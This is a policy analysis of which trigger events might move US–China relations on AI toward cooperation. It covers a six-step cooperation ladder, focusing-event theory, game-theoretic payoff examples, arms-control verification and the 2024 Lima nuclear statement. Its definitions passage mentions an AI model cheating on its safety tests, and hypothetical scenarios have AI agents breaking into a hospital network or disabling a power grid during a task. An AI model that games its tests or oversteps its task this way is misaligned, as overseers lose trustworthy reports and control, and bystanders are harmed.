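# Events that could shift US–China relations on AI toward cooperation

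## What is a trigger event, and what would count as cooperation?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the technology as a source of military and economic strength. Since 2023 their leaders have raised the dangers of AI at several summits, and in 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI risk and to open a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. No binding agreement limits the AI that either country may build or use, and officials on both sides have had reasons not to want one.

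A bad enough shock might outweigh those reasons. Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that he expects mistakes by military AI to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also complained of a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war, and he wants them worked out before a disaster happens.

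Four developments could plausibly change minds in Washington and Beijing: shared evidence that advanced AI systems are dangerously misaligned, an AI-enabled attack that kills many people, a near-miss involving military AI, and parity between the two countries.

### Trigger events

A trigger event is a development that changes what both governments are willing to do about AI. An accident in a Chinese laboratory that alarmed Beijing but not Washington would not qualify. The change can be toward cooperation or away from it, and the same event can cause both. In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026),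 calls this the turning point for restarting US–China talks on AI risk. But two months after the announcement, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to a version with added safeguards.

Some trigger events, such as an attack or a near-miss, are sudden and have a specific date. A near-miss is an event that could have led to a military clash or disaster but was stopped or failed to escalate. Other trigger events are gradual, such as laboratory findings piling up, or the gap between the two countries' best systems narrowing until few people expect it to reopen. A gradual change gives governments more time to think, but they may notice it late or disagree about whether it has happened.

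Events also differ in whether they give a government a reason for restraint or remove an obstacle to it. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would give both governments a reason, but it would not help either verify what the other was doing. Shared evidence of misalignment would also mostly give a reason. A reliable way to monitor what runs in a rival's data centres would remove the verification obstacle without giving either government a reason for restraint. Parity would also mostly remove an obstacle, because it eliminates the gain from racing without making AI more dangerous.

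Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two are often discussed together, but either can occur alone. For example, a model that cheats on its safety tests is misaligned, but its developers may still be able to switch it off. If a criminal writes a program that copies itself across thousands of computers, it may be impossible to stop even though it does exactly what the criminal wanted.

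A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough to let one country impose its will on the other, for instance by disabling the other's weapons. Parity means that neither country can expect to gain or keep such a lead. It would hold even if China stayed a year behind, as long as that gap did not let Washington dictate terms.

### The ladder of cooperation

Bilateral restraint means that each country forgoes something it could do in AI, expecting the other to do the same. Purely domestic rules do not count. For example, six American companies met Trump administration officials on 3 December 2026 and committed to minimum internal controls on their AI work by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Those controls may make American models safer,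 but China is not a party to them and gives up nothing in return.

Cooperation is broader than restraint, and two governments can do much of it without giving anything up. It can be pictured as a ladder with six steps.

1. Talks. Officials meet and tell each other what worries them. US and Chinese economic officials did this in New York in September 2026, where they discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* recounts. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the dialogue took place while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails, which suggests how little a government must concede to take this step.

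2. Parallel statements. Both governments declare the same intention, and neither makes it depend on the other. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

3. Incident notification. One government tells the other when something has gone wrong. Suppose an American company discovers that its software agents have broken into a Chinese hospital's network, and Washington rings Beijing before Beijing concludes that it is under attack. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is meant for warnings of roughly this sort.

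4. Shared testing methods. The two sides compare how they check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected an exchange of "best practices" on this, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

5. Agreed limits. Each country promises to forgo something because the other does. Both might undertake, say, to stop their companies from publishing any model that gives a novice working help with a biological weapon.

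6. Verified limits. Each side can check that the other keeps its promise. A hypothetical case is a cap on the computing power that goes into training any one model, with monitoring equipment in both countries' largest data centres.

The order is rough, since admitting an accident to a rival may well be harder for a government than comparing test questions with it. Proposals can also fall between steps. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published before the May 2026 summit, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests non-binding guidelines that would include shared definitions of high-risk uses and baseline restrictions on what models may do. These would go further than comparing tests, but neither side could rely on them as a limit. Chan wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal or terrorist picks whichever country's model has the weakest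 safeguards.

Bilateral restraint in the strict sense begins only when the two countries agree on limits. The 2024 nuclear statement falls short of that. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country favored human control for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. A parallel statement can still be useful because it shows each side's officials what the other has said in public, but it can also conceal a disagreement. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the American and Chinese accounts of the May 2026 summit and found that the two governments had used the phrase "strategic stability" to mean different things.

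The hardest recent case to classify is the understanding on military AI that followed the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This looks like an agreed limit, but its form is much weaker. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military operations. Until Beijing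 publicly says the same thing as Bessent, the understanding is hard to count even as a full parallel statement.

### Where the two governments start from

The record before any larger shock is short.

- November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.
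- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- September 2026, Washington: the two presidents established that dialogue, set its next round for November, and agreed to create the incident channel.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent described, and Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails".

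ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts from September. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Apart from the names, the sentences on the incident channel are almost the same, and neither defines an incident. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

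The Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies, meets near Miami on 14–15 December 2026, and Trump and Xi are likely to meet privately there for the fourth time since May, according to an Associated Press story carried in Greek as Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Other issues will compete with AI for their time, because the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and the Shenzhen summit left their disputes over AI chips unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

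### Why Washington has resisted

The American objection starts from the United States' lead. A limit on the most advanced systems binds the leader first, and a rival that keeps working in secret, or keeps copying, can use the pause to catch up. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites CBS News for Trump's description of the stakes, "Whoever wins SI wins". Distrust makes the risk look larger. Before the Beijing summit, a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that believes this will doubt that China would honour a limit the United States could not check.

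Some critics suspect that even talks favour Beijing. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says that the year's summits served China's aim of dragging things out and continuing to talk. He was judging the whole relationship, but the same worry applies to the AI dialogue, since China would gain by attending if each round made Washington slower to tighten its technology controls.

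A more radical position is that the United States should reject mutual limits even if China would verifiably keep them. Bessent came close to this when he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to hold their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. The full argument is that a stronger model lets its owner find and fix weaknesses before a weaker model can exploit them, so any limit that narrows the American lead also reduces American security. Limits would also delay the benefits of a technology that Trump calls "almost completely good".

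That reasoning is strong if the danger lies in who owns the best system, but much weaker if it lies in the system itself, because the leading country would then be the first to build something it could not control. The administration has not settled on one view of the danger. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, but a day or so later he explained the joint guardrails by saying that the technology "may be too super".

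Some advocates of an American lead also accept limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the lead as large as possible, but also safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, think this asks too much of the dialogue. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices rather than negotiate treaties, though they accept that red lines might eventually come up, once a long period of contact has restored some trust. They seem to disagree with McGuire largely about timing.

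### Why Beijing has resisted

Beijing suspects that safety talks are a polite way of holding China back. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that many in China see the American-led approach to AI governance as an exclusive club, and believe its language of security hides an intention to contain China. She also describes a difference in habit that affects every level of cooperation. Western negotiators tend to think that rules and openness produce trust over time, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition. To China, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology amid deep distrust therefore looks riskier than no cooperation.

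American conduct reinforces the suspicion. A new US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. From Beijing's perspective, a limit that froze both countries where they stand would keep China in second place. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, meaning anyone may download and modify them, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to restrict such models as a backdoor attack on its competitiveness.

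Beijing may still be open to some forms of cooperation. Chan thinks Xi wants China to be a leader in writing the world's AI rules, and that working visibly with Washington would help him. Chan also expected Xi to seek a limit on how far American technology controls would go. He judged that neither government was likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI capabilities.

Xiao thinks strategic trust is unrealistic for now and instead proposes narrow technical cooperation: exchanges about system failures and accidents, baseline safety principles for high-risk uses, discussion of misuse, and lines of communication for a crisis. Most of these measures fall within the lower four steps of the ladder and are close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend from the American side. Few of them would require either country to build less.

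## How could one event change what two rivals are willing to do?

Persuading Washington and Beijing to limit the AI they build is harder than getting them to talk, because each government must settle its domestic debate in favor of limits, then adopt them without knowing whether its rival will do the same. After an alarming event, a government may have enough domestic support for limits but still be afraid to act first.

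### How events change policy at home

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, drew on interviews with people in US health and transport policy to develop a well-known account of how policy changes within a country. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, summarises it as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions people want the government to fix, the policy stream contains proposals for fixing them, and the politics stream is the political climate. Policy can change when someone joins a problem to an available proposal while the climate favours action. Kingdon calls this brief opportunity a window of opportunity.

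In Kingdon's account, a policy window can open when an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, moves far enough that people start to call it a problem. It can also open after a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time and that moves a problem up the political agenda. An AI-enabled attack would be a focusing event, while parity would work more like an indicator because it is gradual.

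Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events since the 1990s, does not estimate how often they change policy, and he writes that nothing guarantees they will. The rate would be hard to estimate because researchers can't tell how much an event mattered until its effects have appeared, and Birkland has allowed two years for that. Researchers also tend to study fields prone to disasters, so they may be picking cases in which an effect was likely from the start.

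Birkland now thinks that a disaster can multiply the explanations for a problem. He considers his earlier view, that disasters make problems clearer because officials investigate what went wrong and try to prevent a repeat, incomplete at best. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and a shortage of money for violence prevention. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few things it could realistically pass. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the Patriot Act long before the official commission on the attacks had reported. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, points out that Birkland distinguishes such policy change from actual learning.

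An event can also get credit for a change that was already under way. Birkland cites research showing that the American nuclear power industry's political support had collapsed by 1974, before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania that many people believe stopped the industry's growth. The industry even used the accident in its own defence, arguing that its layers of safety equipment had worked.

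If AI policy follows the same pattern, Washington will probably respond to an AI disaster with a policy that people had already drafted, whether or not it addresses the cause. Drafts of tighter export controls on China are at least as easy to find as drafts of joint limits. Kingdon was also describing a single government, while bilateral restraint would require a policy window in Washington to overlap with one in Beijing. He based his account on the US Congress, and the streams may meet differently in a one-party state, perhaps faster if Xi is persuaded and not at all otherwise.

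*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. Chatham House, the London institute that published the study, cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as an international precedent, because it led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. It also cites the 2001 attacks and the 2007–08 financial crisis, but accepts that many crises change nothing. All three examples are successes, so they have the selection problem that Birkland describes. By contrast, Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* discusses several Cold War scares in which technical failures and human errors raised fears of an imminent nuclear attack. He doubts that these scares did much to make governments more open to arms control. Crisis exercises or surveys of officials could test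 more directly whether a crisis would make rivals more willing to cooperate on AI, but few seem to have been published.

### Why a frightened government may still race

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all hold their positions. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay, and anyone who voices a doubt gives the others a reason to leave. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race.

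States are in a worse position than the hunters. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a promise made today may not last. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or trade at sea. Similarly, an AI model that helps American engineers find and repair weaknesses in their own software can also find weaknesses in Chinese software.

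A prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape than an assurance game because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this game to represent the case for racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They reject that case because they think racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe and the winner might not be able to dominate the loser anyway. They concede that racing may make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but they think a country can influence what its opponent does.

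Jervis lists five changes that make cooperation more likely in either game: both sides gain more from mutual cooperation, a side that cooperates alone loses less, a side that exploits the other gains less, a breakdown of cooperation does more harm, and each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. An AI disaster would mainly make a breakdown look more harmful. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and a disaster does little to reduce that fear.

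### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that, leaving disasters aside, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that any racing, by one side or both, brings a probability p of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 10. Each side's expected payoff then falls by 10p in every outcome except mutual restraint.

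| Outcome for one side | General formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 − 10p | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 − 10p | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| It restrains itself alone | −10p | −1 | −3 | −5 |

When p is 0.1, a side that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. It does better to race either way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff from racing alone is 5 − 10p, which falls below 3 when p rises above 0.2. The game then becomes an assurance game, in which a side does better to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better to race, because holding back alone always gives it 1 less than racing together.

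The next step is to work out how much trust restraint requires. Let q be the chance that the other side restrains itself.

- Restraint pays 3q − 10p(1 − q) on average.
- Racing pays q(5 − 10p) + (1 − q)(1 − 10p), which simplifies to 1 + 4q − 10p.
- Restraint is at least as good as racing when q(10p − 1) ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1/(10p − 1).

At p = 0.3, a government would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival will cooperate, and at p = 0.5, at least 25% sure. Just past the turning point, at p = 0.21, it would need to be about 91% sure. A scare that moves p only slightly past the turning point therefore helps little unless the two sides already trust each other a great deal.

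If Washington believes p is 0.3 and Beijing believes it is 0.1, Beijing is still in a prisoner's dilemma and races. Washington would accept mutual restraint, but if it knows what Beijing believes, it puts q near zero and races too. The result is the same with the countries swapped, so both governments must be afraid before fear can lead to restraint. Even if both believe p is 0.3, each will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same, and each may suspect that the other is only pretending to be afraid.

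Assurance can come from reducing the harm of being betrayed. Suppose early warning helps a side that restrained itself while its rival did not to catch up faster, raising its payoff before any disaster from 0 to 0.5. At p = 0.3, the trust required falls from one half to one third. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. He also suggests breaking a large bargain into smaller ones, so neither side loses much by trusting the other once.

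The example assumes that the two countries are equally capable, that each acts as a single decision-maker with no companies or legislature, and that no third country might race instead. It also assumes that each country either races fully or not at all, and that they play the game only once. Repetition can make even a prisoner's dilemma behave like an assurance game, because each side can punish the other later. But leaders who expect a decisive lead may not count on a later round.

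Two other assumptions affect the result more directly. The first is that mutual restraint carries no risk of disaster. If it did, the result would depend on how much risk racing adds, which some supporters of racing think is small. They argue that researchers learn to make advanced AI safe largely by working with it, so slowing down would also delay safety research.

The example also assumes that one side racing alone is as dangerous as both racing. Suppose instead that the probability of disaster is 0.1 if one side races and 0.4 if both do. The payoffs are then 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, −1 for restraining alone and −3 for mutual racing. This is the game of Chicken, which Jervis warns can result when a breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both sides. Each government does best by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, so that the other has to back down.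 More fear would then produce more bluffing and threats, at least for a while.

### Why inspection does not easily solve the problem

With good enough monitoring, neither side would have to trust the other, because each would catch any cheating in time to respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make such deals because the access needed to check a promise can also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.

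In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. The potential cheat keeps its promise only if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it. S is the extra value the deal creates, which a cheating state would forfeit. G is the advantage the new weapons would bring, k is the cost of building them, and δ measures how much the state cares about the future. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive. But more access also gives the monitoring state more military information, and at some point it would rather use that information than keep the deal. If that point comes before monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

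Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

- Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had largely ended the programmes they were looking for. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.
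- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships under construction. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how few stocks of war material it had.
- The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections for intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, when Washington was asking for access to any site at any time. They succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

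AI looks like a difficult case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and do not resemble anything civilian. A single data centre might serve a hospital, a bank and an air force. An inspector who could see enough to check a limit on training might also learn how to copy or sabotage the model. Vaynman and Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. New verification methods could ease the problem.

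If a shared scare convinced both sides that an unrestrained race is more dangerous than they had thought, each would have more to lose from a deal collapsing, so somewhat weaker monitoring might be enough to deter cheating. The scare would not change what inspectors could see on site.

### Five tests for a trigger event

Together, these arguments suggest five conditions that an event should meet if it is to produce bilateral restraint.

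1. Both sides see it. Each government needs evidence that it can examine for itself, and needs to know that the other has seen it. Otherwise one side updates its view of the danger and the other does not, as in the example with p at 0.3 and 0.1. An accident that a company or a ministry keeps secret fails this test however serious it is.

2. Both explain it the same way. Birkland's cases show how many causes people can find for one disaster, even within one country. If American officials blame a Chinese model's weak safeguards and Chinese officials blame American sabotage, they have seen the same event and drawn opposite conclusions.

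3. It is severe enough. In the worked example, a scare that moves p from 0.05 to 0.15 changes nothing, because racing still pays whatever the other side does. Severity here means what the event implies about future danger, which can differ from the number of casualties. A well-understood laboratory result could in principle count for more than a deadly accident with a cause that engineers have already fixed.

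4. Each believes its own systems could cause it. Suppose that Washington thinks Chinese racing brings a disaster with probability 0.3 and American racing is safe. Racing alone then pays it 5, against 3 for mutual restraint, and it also does better to race if China races. Washington would badly want China to stop and would have no reason to stop itself.

5. A checkable measure is ready. The window may close before negotiators can invent a limit and a way to monitor it. Whatever they have ready must also be something that each side can check without exposing too much of its own military or industrial secrets.

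The tests matter most for the top two steps of the ladder, agreed limits and verified limits. Two governments can set up an incident line without agreeing on what caused the last incident, and their disagreement may be a reason to have one. They can also hold talks when neither thinks its own models are dangerous.

Even an event that passed all five tests would not be enough if domestic politics discouraged cooperation. A president facing an election, or a party leader who has promised to overtake the United States, may see the danger and still find restraint too politically damaging at home. But Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book on arms control, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible. An event's effect might therefore depend heavily on who is president when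 it happens.

### How an event can backfire

The worst outcome is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. Xiao, the Tsinghua University expert who favours narrow technical cooperation, warns of this in two essays. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. *Beyond the AI Race* adds that these systems act quickly, which leaves officials less time to work out which has happened. Xiao gives no example, but suppose a Chinese company's AI agents disable part of an American power grid while pursuing a commercial task, and American officials have an hour to decide whether it is the opening move of a war over Taiwan.

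Jervis explains why the damage can continue after the first hours. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too. When the rival objects to its weapons, the government concludes that the rival is planning aggression, since an innocent country would have nothing to fear. He cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning an attack had cause to worry about the alliance. After an AI disaster, Washington might step up work on defensive AI and treat Chinese protests as a sign of guilt. Beijing could make the same mistake about Washington.

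An event can also persuade both sides that the lead matters more than they had thought. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States could stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Its supporters saw the weapon's power as a reason to build it quickly. They replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

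In the worked example, suppose an AI-enabled attack raises both governments' estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3, which would normally turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But the attack also shows how much damage advanced AI can do to an enemy, so the payoff from racing alone, before any disaster, rises from 5 to 8. After subtracting the expected loss from disaster, racing alone is now worth 5, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Both governments are more frightened than before, but they still do better to race unless they put p above 0.5. An event seems more likely to have this effect the more it resembles a successful use of AI as a weapon. An accident that harms the AI's own developers has less of this effect, because it makes the technology look dangerous without making it look useful against a rival.

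Reassuring a rival can limit the damage from a crisis. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also told President John F. Kennedy that Moscow understood it could not successfully attack the United States, which gave Kennedy less reason to strike first. A government whose AI has just caused harm abroad could offer similar reassurance by quickly admitting fault and handing over the technical records. But this would give its rival useful information at a bad moment, and the rival might not believe what it was told.

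Suspicion is sometimes correct, though. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to look for insecurity behind a rival's behaviour, and so treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. An American official who opposes restraint after an AI disaster may fear repeating that error. A Chinese official who remembers how the United States used weapons inspections in Iraq also has reasons to refuse access.

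## What made the 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions possible?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No AI accident prompted the statement, which shows that the two governments can manage some cooperation without a shock.

### From Woodside to Geneva

The American proposal predated the US–China talks on AI. The Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that, before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the US would seek a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop.

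The United States, Britain and France had been coordinating their positions on nuclear conduct since at least 2022, when they submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, and that France and Britain had done the same. He asked China and Russia to match it. According to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, he added that the United States would very much welcome such a statement from the P5, the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises.

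At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister also seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, a kind of red phone. If so, China's top leaders supported the idea behind the incident channel nearly three years before the two countries agreed to create it.

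The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with roughly nine officials on each side. The day before, Capelouto (2024) reported in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* that experts and officials did not expect any pledges.

Each government then published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reports that US officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), reports that Chinese officials objected to American "restrictions and repression" and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks.

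Reports conflict on whether nuclear weapons came up in the talks. The Japan Times (2024) reported that officials from both countries stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war, while a later Reuters story in ThePrint said the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. Both reports could be right if officials mentioned the danger in general terms but did not negotiate over it.

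### Why Geneva went badly

In many American accounts, the mismatch between the delegations was to blame. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account.

The attendance lists make this less clear-cut. China also sent officials from its science ministry, its industry and information technology ministry, and its internet regulator. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel on the American side. It argues that neither government had assigned the talks to an institution with technical capacity and authority over the most advanced models.

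The choice of who led the Chinese team may have mattered more. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that Beijing gave the job to the foreign ministry's department for North America rather than its arms control department. An official who manages relations with Washington is likely to see AI as one of many disputes with the United States.

The two sides also disagreed about what was dangerous. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. In Sullivan's view, Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human intelligence in all areas, so misalignment and loss of control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI. He also said they naturally view any American proposal to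 limit a capability as "a trap".

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested as it claimed. He told the same newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leaders of China's top laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power. He thinks China was behind because it could not keep up, not because it had chosen a different goal.

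If Remler is right, the dismissal in Geneva was at least partly a bargaining position. Strong evidence from a trigger event might persuade an official who thinks loss of control is far-fetched, but it would do less to persuade one who thinks Americans raise the subject to keep China in second place, and who might want a concession on chips before discussing it. It is hard to tell which view the Chinese officials in Geneva held, because Sullivan and Remler both served on the American side and the official Chinese summary does not mention runaway AI.

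### What the two governments said in Lima

Beijing's public position changed at some point in the following six months. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a declaration against using AI in nuclear launches, issued at an international meeting in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan did not dispute the premise. He replied that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

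China may have found it easier to accept one sentence it had negotiated itself than a longer text from a conference. Washington had also put its own policy in writing. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) notes that an October 2024 US national security memo prohibited using AI to get around existing launch protocols.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The main Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but omits two other points in the American text. Later the same day, the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents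 in Lima* (2024), which includes both points.

| Point | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety | Included | Absent | Included |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Included | Absent | Included |

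China's main readout did not mention military AI, but a second Chinese document did, in wording so close to the American text that the two sides must have settled most of it in advance. This makes the Lima statement firmer than the 2026 Shenzhen understanding, for which no matching Chinese text has appeared.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it does not define human control. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which would also cover warning sensors, communications and planning software.

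### Why it worked without a disaster

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought they should start from a basic principle.

Agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions required almost no sacrifice from Biden or Xi. A leader who lets a machine decide on nuclear war gives up the greatest power of the office, so each had reason to keep a human in charge whatever the other did. Neither had to trust the other. In the terms used for the earlier worked example, this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

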